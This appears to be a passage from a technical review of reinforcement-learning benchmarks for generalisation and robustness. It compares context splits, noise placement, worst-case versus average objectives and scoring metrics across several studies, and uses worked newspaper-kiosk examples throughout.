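The study tested two standard algorithms, PPO and A2C, and two methods meant to improve generalisation. EPOpt concentrates training on the tenth of episodes with the lowest reward, and RL² gives the agent a memory so that it can adapt. The study trained each method on each version and tested it on all three. It measured the percentage of episodes in which the agent reached a goal, because rewards can change with the context even when behaviour does not.

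| Method | Trained and tested on default | Trained and tested on random | Tested on different version |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A2C | 78.1 | 76.6 | 63.7 |
| PPO | 78.2 | 70.6 | 48.4 |
| EPOpt with A2C | 2.5 | 7.7 | 2.4 |
| EPOpt with PPO | 85.4 | 85.2 | 59.3 |
| RL² with A2C | 45.8 | 46.3 | 33.5 |
| RL² with PPO | 22.2 | 29.9 | 21.4 |

The figures are averages over the six tasks. The RL² agents used a recurrent network, while the other agents here used a simpler feed-forward one. The middle column, which Packer and colleagues call interpolation, is a same-distribution test. The last column combines three tests, and in two of them the agent had trained only on the default version.

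They conclude that plain algorithms generalise better than the specialised methods, but the table better supports a weaker claim, that plain algorithms trained on varied contexts already did well in similar contexts. EPOpt improved on PPO in every column and had the best score in the middle one. With A2C, EPOpt failed to learn even the default tasks, so its low scores elsewhere don't show how well it generalises. RL² had a milder form of the same problem.

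The ranges are another reason for caution, because the designers picked them by hand so that a policy trained on the default version would struggle in the random version and fail in the extreme one. Part of the decline from left to right therefore results from that choice.

### CARL and the shape of the training set

Packer and colleagues trained agents either in a single context or across a box of contexts. CARL, a library that Benjamins and colleagues first released in 2021, lets researchers choose sets of contexts with other shapes. It adds 145 adjustable features to well-known environments, and nearly all of these features change the dynamics.

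One experiment used three training sets for CartPole, varying the length of the pole and the time between the agent's decisions. The first set covered all combinations of the two features within their ranges. The second let the features vary together only slightly, and the third held one feature at a single value while the other varied. For each set, the experimenters sampled 1,000 training contexts and 1,000 test contexts, trained ten agents and ran five episodes per test context.

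Agents trained on the rectangle did fairly well inside it and in sizeable areas outside it. No agent coped reliably with new combinations or with extrapolation. Benjamins and colleagues expected wider training to help, but among the agents that received context information, those with the narrowest training set coped best with long gaps between decisions, a result they don't explain. They also write that the context information was pole length and gravity, but the experiment varied the decision interval, not gravity, so it is unclear whether these agents received both features that changed.

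Later benchmarks kept the idea of adjustable contexts but changed what the context does to the agent's task.

### Contexts that demand opposite actions

When a pole gets slightly longer, a good policy usually needs only a slight adjustment. Benad, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts*, introduced the Actuator Inversion Benchmark for cases where small adjustments are not enough. In many of its tasks the context includes a number c, either 1 or −1, which multiplies the agent's action:

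$$P^c(s' \mid s, a) = P(s' \mid s,\; c \cdot a)$$

Changing the context c from 1 to −1 reverses the effect of a push, so a push that moved a cart left now moves it right. The correct pushes in the two contexts are therefore opposite, and averaging them gives no push. Other tasks swap two controls, so that a command meant for a robot's shoulder moves its wrist.

The second feature is usually an ordinary physical one. Each environment has a training set of 20 contexts, a second set of 20 from the same ranges, and a third set of 20 in which the physical feature lies outside its training range. In the benchmark's CartPole task, this feature is pole length, which runs from 0.3 to 0.85 in training and from 0.1 to 0.3 or 0.85 to 2 in the third set. For each method, the experimenters trained ten agents and ran each one ten times in every context, for a total of 2,000 episodes per set.

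Both values of c occur in training, so the out-of-range set tests whether an agent can still respond correctly to a familiar reversal when the pole is unusually long or short. It doesn't test whether the agent can handle a reversal it has never met.

Incompatible contexts lower the scores of agents that cannot tell them apart. On a scale where 1 is the top of each task's range, context-blind agents trained across all the contexts scored 0.71 in tasks where one policy can suit every context and 0.41 in tasks with incompatible contexts. Context-aware agents scored 0.71 and 0.74 respectively, so the second group of tasks was not simply harder. But these scores pool all three sets, including the training contexts, so much of the gap comes from how well the agents learned the task, not from how well they generalised.

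A set of 20 contexts also covers two features thinly. If a policy fails in 5% of the test range, 20 contexts drawn at random have about a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of all missing that part, and running more episodes in the same contexts would not reveal the failures. With 1,000 contexts, as in the CARL experiment, the chance is negligible.

### New rules, new cars and new junctions

A context can also change the rule by which the environment evolves. *TAPE* (Pan, 2026) gives the agent a row of 32 cells, each black or white. At each step the agent flips one cell, and then a hidden rule recolours every cell according to its own colour and the colours of its two neighbours. Three cells can form eight patterns, and a rule assigns black or white to each pattern, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. The agent has 32 steps to turn the whole row white.

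Thirty rules were reserved for testing. With 20 training runs per method, the best learned agents succeeded in 8.2% of episodes under the training rules and 5.6% under the held-out ones. The success rates of all seven learned methods were between 2 and 3 percentage points lower under the held-out rules.

The kind of test a held-out rule provides depends on how the designer describes the context. If the rule is identified by its number, it is a new value of an unordered feature, the hardest case in the order of difficulty above, since rule 110 is not between rules 109 and 111 in any useful sense. The rule can equally be described as a list of eight entries, each black or white. It then counts as a new combination, because the agent has almost certainly met both versions of every entry in training.

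The success rates are the safest of Pan's figures to use. The paper's figures for how many cells were wrong at the end of an episode contradict the rest. DQN, a standard learning algorithm, finished with at most 10% of the cells wrong in 13.2% of training-rule episodes. Even if every cell was wrong in all the other episodes, the average share of wrong cells could not exceed about 88%, but the paper gives 92.7%.

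| Study | What the context changes | Training contexts | Test contexts | Episodes per test context | Training runs |
|---|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Packer and colleagues | Two or three physical features | One, or a new one each episode | One, or a new one each episode | 1,000, or 1 | 5 |
| Benjamins and colleagues, CartPole | Pole length and decision interval | 1,000 | 1,000 | 5 | 10 |
| Benad and colleagues | Physical features and effects of actions | 20 | 20 in range, 20 outside | 10 | 10 |
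| Pan | Rule that updates the cells | All rules in the training set | 30 held-out rules | 20 | 20 |

Other recent work uses more realistic contexts. *SPARC* (2025) tests racing agents on vehicles that they did not drive in training, and *IntersectionZoo* (2025) varies traffic conditions. Cars differ in many ways at once, and a new car's weight and power may lie between those of the training cars or far beyond them. The features of the held-out cars therefore matter as much as their number.

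### When the training range decides the winner

A ranking of methods can depend on where the designer ends the training range. In *GRAM* (2024), a paper on robot control, widening the training range to include a 9 kg load changed which method did best.

The newspaper kiosk shows how this can happen. One method learns the best order for each average demand it meets in training, and treats any higher demand as if it were the highest it has met. The other is a cautious rule that always orders 150 copies. If average demand in training ranges from 80 to 120 customers, the learned method orders 137 copies when average demand rises to 140.

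| Average demand in the test | Regret, trained on 80 to 120 | Regret, trained on 80 to 140 | Regret, always ordering 150 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 44 |
| 140 | 34 | 0 | 4 |

At a demand of 140, the cautious rule beats the method trained on the narrower range but loses to the same method trained on the wider one. Changing only the training range reverses the result because 140 lies outside the narrower range, where it tests extrapolation, but inside the wider range, where a fixed rule offers little benefit.

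A designer who reports only the narrow-range result might conclude that caution generalises better than adaptation. That would be fair if nobody could have anticipated the demand. But if the shop could easily have included a demand of 140 in its simulator, the practical answer would be to widen the training range. Repeating the comparison with several training ranges would show where the ranking changes.

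### No common measure of distance

It would help if designers could report how far each test context is from the training contexts. Researchers have not agreed on how to measure this distance, and the obvious measures give conflicting results.

The simplest way is to measure each feature in units of its training range. A demand of 60 is 20 above the shop's training maximum, and a lead time of 10 is 4 above its maximum, so each is one range-width outside its training range. But with the other feature at its lowest training value, the shop needs 180 bottles in the first context and 220 in the second.

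Equal steps in one feature can also have very unequal effects. Benjamins and colleagues trained an agent on a standard pendulum and then varied one feature at a time from 0.1 to 2.2 times its default. Changing the range of starting angles made hardly any difference. The task abruptly became hard when the maximum speed fell below about 0.7 times its default, while changing the pendulum's length had a more gradual effect. They conclude that the effect of a change is hard to predict, even in such a simple environment.

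Changes in two features can also cancel out, as higher demand and a higher cost did for the kiosk. A pole twice as long under twice the gravity topples at about the same rate as the default pole. Both feature values are far from their defaults, but the context may look familiar to the agent. The same group suspected that this cancellation explained why agents without context information did better when gravity and pole length varied together.

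A second approach compares how environments behave. Pan summarised each rule by statistics such as how many cells change at each step, and picked rules whose statistics were far apart. As a result, 22 of the 30 test rules were chaotic, which means they produce irregular patterns. The paper reports this and advises readers to look at the results for each type of rule.

Chaotic rules are hard even for a planner that already knows them. A planner that knew the rule and tried out random sequences of actions reached the goal in one of two episodes under stable rules, one of six under periodic rules and none of 22 under chaotic rules. Spreading the test rules widely had made the test harder as well as more varied, so part of the learned agents' decline may be due to this difficulty rather than a failure to generalise.

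Pan also tested a controller that tracks how well each candidate rule fits what it has seen. It succeeded in 27.3% of episodes under training rules and 20.2% under held-out ones. If its candidates included the held-out rules, those rules were not new to it, and the 7-point drop would have to come from their being harder. The paper mentions trying candidate lists with and without the held-out rules but does not specify which list produced these figures.

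Agents can also be trained and tested on a single rule to check whether they can learn it. Two learning methods succeeded at least 99% of the time on rules 0 and 4, but never on rules 30, 108, 110 and 204. Rule 204 is easy because every cell keeps its colour, so an agent that flips each black cell once always finishes within 32 steps. Since the agents were tested on the same rule they were trained on, they failed on rule 204 because they had not learned the task.

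A third approach measures the distance from context A to context B as the regret, in B, of the best policy for A. This distance reflects what matters to the shop, but it depends on the direction. For the kiosk, going from an average demand of 100 to 140 gives a regret of 142, but going from 140 to 100 gives only 58. The measure also requires the best policy for every context, which is rarely available outside small examples. A designer can instead train a specialist policy for each context, but a poorly trained specialist will distort the distances.

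Benad and colleagues ask the simpler question of whether one policy can do well in all the contexts without memory or context information. By that standard, masses of 0.5 and 1.5 can be compatible, but contexts that differ only in the sign of c are not. This test is useful for spotting incompatible contexts, but it doesn't rank compatible ones.

### Tuning on the test contexts

A carefully chosen split loses its value if the designer uses the test results to improve the agent. Every learning algorithm has settings, such as the size of each update, and researchers usually try several. Suppose they try 20 equally good settings, and each test score has a standard error of 3 percentage points. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the best of the 20 scores will be about 5.6 points too high on average, which gives the agent an advantage in comparisons with an untuned one.

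Using test results to guide design can produce lucky scores, and it can also change what the test measures. If the designer sees the shop's agent fail at a lead time of 10 days and adds such lead times to the training set, the agent may become more useful, but the old test no longer measures extrapolation. The same happens more slowly when many research groups keep the ideas that score well on one public set of test contexts.

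For each version of a task, Packer and colleagues chose the settings that worked best when the agent was tested on the version it had trained on. They therefore did not use the extreme contexts to choose settings for agents trained on the random version. However, settings chosen for familiar contexts may be poor for unfamiliar ones, much as Zhao and colleagues found when they picked algorithms by training return.

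In the Actuator Inversion Benchmark, Benad and colleagues left the settings of the underlying learning algorithm at standard values, but they compared design choices for their own method on six of the benchmark's environments. For example, they hid 40% of the inputs to one component during training because that share worked best. Their method scored 0.79 overall, against 0.73 for agents that received the context directly. They describe no separate validation contexts, and if they used the test contexts to compare design choices, the 0.79 is probably somewhat too high.

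The usual remedy is a third set of contexts, for validation, which the designer can use as often as necessary. For an extrapolation test, the validation contexts should also lie outside the training range. The shop's designer could train on lead times of 2 to 6 days, choose settings by the results at 8 days, and test the chosen agent once at 10 days. This tests only how well the agent handles longer lead times. The same settings may still fail when demand rises, so a designer who cares about both changes needs validation contexts for both.

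## Where noise is added and at what stage

A designer who adds noise must decide where it enters, how long each random draw lasts and whether the agent trains with it. The same amount of noise can require quite different behaviour from the agent depending on these choices.

### One decision step

Gu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Gymnasium*, built a benchmark of more than 60 control and robotics tasks in which disturbances can enter at several points. One decision step in their model runs as follows:

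$$\tilde{s}_t = D_s(s_t), \quad a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid \tilde{s}_t), \quad \tilde{a}_t = D_a(a_t), \quad s_{t+1} \sim P(\cdot \mid s_t, \tilde{a}_t), \quad \tilde{r}_t = D_r(r_t)$$

The agent receives a disturbed version of the state and picks an action. The environment carries out a disturbed version of that action and moves to a new state according to a transition function P, which may also differ from the normal one. Finally, the agent receives a disturbed reward.

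Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *RobustRLlib*, add delays to this list, along with changes to the scene or the goal. For the water shop, the entry points look like this:

| Entry point | Example |
|---|---|
| Observation | Staff miscount the bottles on the shelf |
| Action | The shop orders 60 bottles and the supplier sends 55 |
| Transition | Daily sales become more erratic, or bottles break in storage |
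| Reward | The accounts record the wrong profit |
| Timing | The agent sees yesterday's stock count instead of today's |
| Context | Average sales differ from one year to the next |

Reward noise can harm an agent only while it is learning, because a frozen policy doesn't use rewards to choose its actions. Chen and colleagues therefore add reward noise during training and test the frozen policy without it.

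The size of observation noise means little without the units. Gu and colleagues add noise with the same standard deviation, such as 0.1, to every component of the state. Chen and colleagues also offer noise scaled to how much each component normally varies. Scaling would matter a lot for a shop, because an error of 10 is trivial in a count of 5,000 bottles but unrealistic in a lead time of 3 days.

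### Misreported demand and erratic demand

Suppose the newspaper kiosk records how many customers come each day, including those it turns away. The records have a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 40. Demand may really vary that much. Or demand may have a standard deviation of only 20, and the clerk may make random errors with a standard deviation of about 35. Together these would also give a standard deviation of about 40, because 20² + 35² is roughly 40².

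| What is really happening | Order of 117 earns | Order of 134 earns |
|---|---:|---:|
| Demand is erratic | 677 | 688 |
| Demand is steady but misreported | 744 | 729 |

A seller needs more stock if demand is erratic, but if demand is only misreported, the seller should keep the old order and have demand recorded more accurately. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the records look the same in both cases, but counting the unsold copies would soon show which explanation is right.

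A rule that calculates its order from the records would choose 134 in both cases. A learning agent might do better if its reward is the money in the till, because it can discover by trial and error that ordering 117 earns more, however bad the records are. But if its reward comes from accounts based on the same faulty records, it will learn to order 134. Whether disturbing the observations does harm can therefore depend on whether the same disturbance also affects the reward.

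Faulty records matter more when average demand changes, because the agent then has to rely on them to track the change. It can average over more days to cancel out the errors, but it will react more slowly to real changes.

### Redrawn, held or chosen by an adversary

Noise with the same distribution at any one time can be easy or impossible to adapt to, depending on how long each random value lasts. Chen and colleagues make this duration an explicit setting in their library, where ordinary sensor noise changes at every step and a sensor bias keeps the same value for a whole episode.

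Suppose the kiosk's demand varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 20, and a random amount with a standard deviation of 35 is added to it. If that amount is redrawn every morning, the best the kiosk can do is order 134 copies and earn 688 a day. If it is drawn once a year, always ordering 134 still earns an average of 688 a day over many years, but an agent that works out the year's average demand in the first few weeks can adjust its order and earn close to 744.

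Noise held fixed for an episode is a random context, so agents that can identify the context do better in tests with such noise. When noise is redrawn at every step, agents benefit mostly from keeping a suitable safety margin.

An adversary chooses the disturbance to harm the agent's performance instead of drawing it at random. Gu and colleagues used a language model as the adversary. It received a description of the task, the current state and the reward, and returned a false state for the agent to act on. These attacks lowered the score of a simulated four-legged robot trained with PPO more than uniform random noise did, and attacks every 100 steps lowered it more than attacks every 500.

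The random noise in that comparison was uniform between 0.2 and 0.8, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of only about 0.17, so most of it is a constant offset. By the definitions used here, it combines a mean shift with added noise. The comparison doesn't show how the language model would fare against noise centred on zero.

### The worst case and the average

Robust reinforcement learning lets an adversary pick the environment, so it maximises the lowest expected return $J(\pi, P)$ over a set of environments $\mathcal{P}$. Domain randomisation draws the environment at random from the same set and maximises the average:

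$$\max_\pi \mathbb{E}_{P \sim \mathcal{U}(\mathcal{P})}\left[J(\pi, P)\right]$$

Here $\mathcal{U}(\mathcal{P})$ is the uniform distribution over the set.

The two objectives can lead to very different policies. Suppose the kiosk's mean demand is 60, 100 or 140, with a standard deviation of 20 in each case. Any fixed order earns least when the mean is 60, so the worst-case objective leads to the best order for that context, 77 copies.

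| Order | Mean 60 | Mean 100 | Mean 140 | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 77 copies | 424 | 602 | 615 | 547 |
| 117 copies | 366 | 744 | 922 | 677 |

The cautious order earns 58 more in the worst context, but 130 less on average if the three contexts are equally likely. It is a good choice only if a bad year could ruin the kiosk, or if low demand is much more likely than the other two.

In *RRLS*, Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues (2024) measured both objectives on simulated robots. Their benchmark has six control tasks, and they used five in the main comparison. In each task, they varied three physical features, such as friction and torso mass, which stayed fixed throughout an episode. They trained each method ten times and tested every policy on a regular grid of these features' values.

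The comparison covered five methods:

- TD3, a standard learning algorithm, trained only with the default features.
- Domain randomisation drew new features from the test ranges for each training episode.
- M2TD3 trained against an adversary that chose the features from those ranges.
- RARL trained against an adversary that pushed the robot with outside forces.
- NR-MDP trained against an adversary that altered the agent's actions.

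Zouitine and colleagues scaled the scores below so that TD3 is 0 and M2TD3 is 1. They scaled each column separately, so scores cannot be compared between columns.

| Method | Worst case | Average |
|---|---:|---:|
| TD3 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Domain randomisation | 0.52 | 1.68 |
| M2TD3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| RARL | 0.33 | −0.30 |
| NR-MDP | −0.58 | −0.58 |

M2TD3 had the best worst-case performance and domain randomisation had the best average performance, as expected from their objectives. RARL did better than TD3 in the worst case but worse on average, which a benchmark reporting only worst-case performance would not have shown.

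The worst-case ranking is uncertain, however, because scores vary widely between training runs, especially on a task where a simulated human has to stand up. M2TD3's worst-case score on that task was 1.0 with a spread of 3.3, and domain randomisation's was 0.04 with a spread of 4.1.

Some test ranges are also centred far from the default value. For example, the four-legged robot's torso mass has a default of 0.33 but a test range of 0.1 to 3.0, so masses drawn uniformly from that range average nearly five times the default. Domain randomisation over such a range prepares the agent for a shift in the mean as well as for more variation, whereas TD3 first encounters both in the test.

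Some adversaries can change the environment during an episode, after seeing each action. In theory this gives the same result as picking one environment for the whole episode, provided that the adversary's choice in one state doesn't restrict its choice in any other. That condition doesn't hold for a real robot, because its torso can't weigh 1 kg when it crouches and 3 kg when it jumps. Training against an adversary that can make such changes can then produce a policy that prepares for combinations of conditions that can't occur.

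### Whether robustness to one disturbance carries over

Policies trained with NR-MDP, which alters the agent's actions during training, did worse than plain TD3 when the robot's physical features changed. Training for robustness to changes in one part of the system can therefore make a policy worse when another part changes.

Chen and colleagues tested this on a larger scale. Their library contains 17 robust methods and 6 standard ones, and the full evaluation covers 273 disturbance settings. For most tests, they trained each method five times on the normal task, froze the policy and ran it for 20 episodes in each setting. They scaled scores so that 0 is usually the score of a random policy and 100 that of an expert or other strong reference.

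In their main comparison, Chen and colleagues used 20 methods and 220 settings, and sorted the settings into four levels of severity. Scores for both robust and standard methods fell as the disturbances grew. The robust methods led by 10.3 points at the mildest level and by 5.1 points at the most severe.

Part of this lead comes from the base algorithms that the robust methods are built on. When Chen and colleagues compared each robust method with its base algorithm, the average gains were 5.5 and 6.6 points for the two families that learn by interacting with the environment. For the three families that learn from fixed data, the average gains ranged from −0.1 to 3.8 points, and the margin of error included zero for two of them.

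The 220 settings also have little variety for such a large set. In 212 of them, the designers changed a physical feature such as gravity, friction or motor strength and held it at the new value. These settings mainly test generalisation to new physical contexts. In the other eight, they altered the agent's actions in a maze task.

A smaller set of 44 settings, using a one-legged hopping robot, compared the entry points more evenly. Among methods that learn by interaction, a version of domain randomisation did best under changed dynamics and delayed actions. ATLA-SA, which trains against an adversary that falsifies observations, did best under disturbed observations and disturbed actions. Chen and colleagues conclude that the disturbance a method was designed for doesn't reliably predict where it will do best, although both of these methods led on the disturbance they were designed for and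 on one other. The methods that learn from fixed data showed no such pattern.

ATLA-SA also trained for about 5 million steps, compared with 2 million for ordinary PPO, and in this task it had a memory of the last 100 steps. These advantages may partly explain its lead, since they would help against many kinds of disturbance.

Chen and colleagues tested the strongest method of each type under several disturbances at once, on the hopping robot and on a robot arm that pushes an object. Both methods fell below half their normal score and did worse than under any single disturbance. On the hopping robot, a score below half was almost inevitable, since a delay of only one or two control steps (8 to 16 milliseconds) removed about two thirds of the score by itself.

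In the extreme test of the arm, the masses of its parts could range from 0.03 to 32 times their normal values. The reported results don't show, for either experiment, whether the combined loss was larger or smaller than the sum of the separate losses, so we can't tell whether the disturbances made one another worse.

The size of a change to the input is also a poor guide to how much it harms performance. Chen and colleagues tested a model that controls a two-armed robot from camera images. Heavy blur changed the images by only 13% but cut performance to a third of its normal level. A change in brightness altered the images seven times as much but had almost no effect on performance.

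### The case for training with the expected noise

Gu and colleagues compared adding noise during both training and testing with adding it only during testing. They added random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1 or 0.15 to the observations or actions of a simulated running robot controlled by PPO. Scores fell as the noise grew, and they fell faster when the agent had not trained with noise.

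This agrees with the kiosk example, where the order learned from noisy demand earned 11 more on noisy days than the order learned from clean demand. In another experiment by Gu and colleagues, a method designed to keep a walking robot within safety limits scored higher with noise than without it, which suggests that some noise can also help an agent to learn. However, a second method of the same kind quickly got worse.

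However, training with noise does not remove its effect. Gu and colleagues also tested IPPO, the algorithm that did best in MABIM's demand tests, on a running robot whose joints several agents control together. IPPO's score fell when noise affected the observations, actions or rewards, even though the agents had trained with it. A related algorithm's score also fell, but by less when the noise affected only some of its agents.

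### The Indoor-Training Effect

*The Indoor-Training Effect* (Bono, Madan and colleagues, 2024) reports cases where agents trained without noise did better in a noisy test than agents trained with it. The name comes from tennis, where a player who practises indoors can master the basic strokes without the wind, and may then play better outdoors than someone who always practised in it.

They built small grid versions of three Atari games, PacMan, Pong and Breakout, and listed every state each game could reach. This let them calculate the probability $p_{ij}$ of moving from state i to state j after a given action. Before each game, they drew a random number $\delta_{ij}$ for each transition from a normal distribution with mean 0, and changed the probabilities to

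$$\mathcal{T}_\delta(s_i, a, s_j) = \frac{|S|\,p_{ij} + \delta_{ij}}{|S| + \sum_j \delta_{ij}}$$

where |S| is the number of states. The spread of the random numbers was 0.1 in the low-noise version and 0.5 in the high-noise version. Transitions that were impossible in the original game could now happen, so PacMan might move right and find the game in a completely different position.

The formula can produce negative probabilities, because about half the random numbers are negative and most transition probabilities start at zero. The paper does not explain how the simulator handles them. If it sets them to zero and rescales the rest, and if 0.1 and 0.5 are standard deviations, about 4% of moves would end in a random position at low noise and 17% at high noise.

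The 60 versions of the games (33 of PacMan, 18 of Pong and 9 of Breakout) differed in layout, in noise and in how the ghosts or the opponent's paddle moved. Eighteen had no noise or other special change, so the effect did not appear in 60 separate comparisons.

In each comparison, one agent trained in the original game and another in the changed game, then both played the changed game. The agents used Q-learning and SARSA, two classical algorithms that keep a table of the estimated value of every action in every state. Bono and colleagues trained 500 agents for each condition, with 1,000 games per agent.

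In PacMan's hardest layout, agents trained without noise did better than agents trained with it at both noise levels, with both algorithms and with two ways of exploring. The result also appeared in other PacMan layouts, although the noise-trained agents did better in some PacMan games. In Pong and Breakout, the agents trained without noise did at least as well as the noise-trained agents. A further experiment replaced the random numbers with ghosts that could teleport. Agents trained with ordinary ghosts did better against the teleporting ghosts than agents trained with teleporting ghosts.

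Bono and colleagues show the size of the effect only in graphs. In the text they report that the differences are statistically significant (p < 0.001), but this is a weak guide to size, because with 500 agents per condition a gap of about a fifth of a standard deviation would reach that level.

### Why clean training can win

Bono and colleagues attribute the effect to what the agents explored. For each pair of agents, they measured the share of state–action combinations that only one of the two had tried. This share was higher on average in pairs where the noise-trained agent won. Training without noise therefore seems to work well as long as the agent encounters the same situations as it would in the noisy game.

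They define the reward gap as the clean-trained agent's reward minus the noise-trained agent's, and report that it correlates with the difference in exploration at 0.43 in PacMan and 0.26 in Pong. Taken literally, this means clean training helped most where the agents had explored different things, which contradicts the averages. The sign is probably a mistake, but even with the right sign, the correlation would not prove that exploration caused the effect.

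No policy can beat the noisy game's best policy in that game, so if the noise-trained agents lost there, they had not found it. Noise must have made learning harder, and the kiosk example shows how that can happen. Suppose the kiosk is given the standard deviation of its training demand but has to estimate the mean from a limited number of training days, and then sells on noisy days.

| Training days | Trained on clean demand | Trained on noisy demand |
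|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 660 | 636 |
| 3 | 671 | 670 |
| 10 | 675 | 682 |
| Unlimited | 677 | 688 |

With only a few training days, the clean-trained kiosk earns more because it estimates the mean more accurately. From the fourth training day onwards, the noise-trained kiosk earns more because its estimate is accurate enough for it to benefit from its larger safety margin.

This explanation could still hold even though the Atari agents' scores had levelled off by the end of training. Their learning rate stayed at 0.05 throughout, so every random jump kept disturbing the estimated values. More games would not necessarily have removed the resulting errors.

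The kind of noise matters as well. In the kiosk, noise changes the best order from 117 to 134, so an agent has something to learn from it. In the Atari games, a random jump is about equally likely whatever the agent does, and it can lead almost anywhere. If a jump happens with probability ε and its destination doesn't depend on the action, the value of an action is

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\left[(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')] + \varepsilon \bar{V}\right]$$

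where $\mathbb{E}[V(s')]$ is the expected value of the next state in the original game and $\bar{V}$ is the average value after a jump. The last term is the same for every action, so it doesn't affect which one is best. The noise acts roughly like a lower discount factor, $\gamma(1-\varepsilon)$ instead of $\gamma$, which makes distant rewards count for less. The best way to play is therefore probably much the same with noise as without it. Training with the noise had little to teach the agents and made everything else harder to learn.

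This may explain why Gu and colleagues found the opposite. A running robot can adopt a steadier gait to cope with unreliable sensors or motors, but it is hard to see how PacMan could prepare for being moved to a random position. The two studies also used different algorithms. Bono and colleagues repeated the PacMan experiments with DQN, which replaces the table with a neural network, and reported consistent results. However, all their evidence comes from small games.

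A designer can train agents with and without noise, giving each the same amount of training, and compare them in the same noisy test. If the agent trained without noise performs better, it is worth training both for longer before concluding that noise should be left out of training.

### Randomness as a test for memorisation

Researchers originally added randomness to Atari games because the games were fully deterministic, which let an agent get a high score by memorising a sequence of button presses and ignoring the screen. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) demonstrates this with a deliberately crude algorithm called the Brute, which records the sequences it has tried and repeats the best one. In an earlier evaluation, the Brute beat the best learning method of the time in 45 of 55 games.

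The proposed remedy was "sticky actions", which give the game a 25% chance at each step of repeating the previous action instead of carrying out the new one. The table compares average scores with and without this change.

| Game | Brute, deterministic | Brute, sticky | DQN, deterministic | DQN, sticky |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
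| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

The Brute's scores collapsed, while DQN's hardly changed. Both algorithms trained with sticky actions before being scored with them, so the experiment shows that the Brute's way of learning fails when the same actions can lead to different results. It does not show what happens when a sequence memorised without randomness is replayed with it.

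Starting each game from a random position leaves the rest of the game deterministic, so an agent can still exploit a perfectly timed sequence of actions once it recognises where it is.

Sticky actions expose an agent that ignores the state, but an agent can also memorise things about the state. For example, the ordering agent learned that one Tuesday in March was busy. If the supplier sometimes repeats the previous day's order by mistake, the agent will make a little less profit but will still know about the busy Tuesday. Only a test on a different year would reveal that it has memorised the date.

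Zhang, Vinyals, Munos and Bengio found in *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) that common ways of adding randomness do not necessarily prevent or detect overfitting. Agents that score well under noise therefore still need to be tested in held-out contexts. *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (2018) presents separate tests for memorisation in control tasks, and reports more overfitting when agents had to work from natural images.

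## Scoring performance across contexts

Testing a policy in held-out contexts produces one return per context, and most published comparisons reduce these returns to a single score. Which policy ranks highest can depend on the score used.

### Two policies in four contexts

Suppose the water shop is choosing between a policy that places large orders and one that places small orders. Both were trained on a year with the usual demand and costs, and the designer tests them on three other years. The profits below are invented, in thousands, and have no measurement error.

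| Context | Large orders | Small orders | Best policy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Training year | 95 | 70 | 100 |
| Busy year | 180 | 120 | 200 |
| Quiet year | 20 | 40 | 50 |
| Year with high purchase costs | −5 | 5 | 10 |

$J(c)$ is a policy's return in context $c$, and $J^*(c)$ is the return of the best policy for $c$. $\bar J_{tr}$ and $\bar J_{te}$ are the policy's average returns over the training and test contexts. The ratio uses the best policy as its reference.

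| Score on the three test years | Formula | Large orders | Small orders | Favours |
|---|---|---:|---:|---|
| Average return | $\bar J_{te}$ | 65 | 55 | Large |
| Train–test difference | $\bar J_{tr} - \bar J_{te}$ | 30 | 15 | Small |
| Percentage change | $100\,(\bar J_{te} - \bar J_{tr})/\bar J_{tr}$ | −32% | −21% | Small |
| Average ratio to the reference | mean of $J(c)/J^*(c)$ | 0.27 | 0.63 | Small |
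| Average regret | mean of $J^*(c) - J(c)$ | 22 | 32 | Large |
| Largest regret | $\max_c\,[J^*(c) - J(c)]$ | 30 | 80 | Large |
| Worst context | $\min_c J(c)$ | −5 | 5 | Small |
| Worst two contexts | mean of the two lowest $J(c)$ | 7.5 | 22.5 | Small |

The large-order policy has the higher average return only because it earns 60 more in the busy year. Which policy has the higher average therefore depends on how often each context occurs. If the other two kinds of year are equally likely, the small-order policy earns more on average when fewer than one year in five is busy.

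Average regret ranks policies in the same order as average return when both cover the same contexts, because it subtracts each policy's average return from the same number, the average of the best achievable returns. It is still useful because it separates avoidable loss from loss that no policy could prevent. Ranking policies by their largest regret can give a different order, but the largest regret tends to come from contexts where the most reward is at stake.

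Designers rarely know the best policy, so some training methods estimate regret by subtracting the agent's average return from the best return of a second agent. If the second agent is also poor, the estimate is too low. Other methods use the agent's own predictions of its return. *No Regrets* (2024) checked two such estimates in a simulated robot-navigation task, using 2,500 levels spread evenly by success rate, from never solved to always solved. One estimate rose slightly with the agent's success rate, although true regret in a solvable level should fall as success rises. This is probably because the agent sees little of its surroundings and predicts its return badly.

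### Differences and percentage changes

The small-order policy scores better on the train–test difference partly because it did worse in training. Kirk and colleagues point out that an agent that acts at random does about equally badly everywhere, so its difference is near zero. They recommend using the measure only to supplement test performance, for example to break a tie.

*How the level sampling process impacts zero-shot generalisation in deep reinforcement learning* (2023) reports that several agents had similar scores on the original training levels and the test levels because they did badly on both. They tended to do well on the levels that their own training methods had generated, which had drifted away from the original ones.

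The train–test difference is also of little use when one context is more profitable than another. After mean demand rose at the newspaper kiosk, the old order earned more than before, so the difference was negative despite a regret of 142.

Percentage change divides the difference by the training score, which makes tasks with different units easier to compare but keeps the other faults. *Context-Aware Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Racing* (Moustafa and Dusparic, 2025) uses it to measure generalisation. The agents drive simulated model cars against one or three opponents on two tracks. The context is two numbers that scale the opponents' speed and how sharply they steer. In training, both lie between −0.15 and 0.15. The test runs 50 laps in each of 49 contexts on a grid from −0.3 to 0.3, and 9 of these contexts lie inside the training range.

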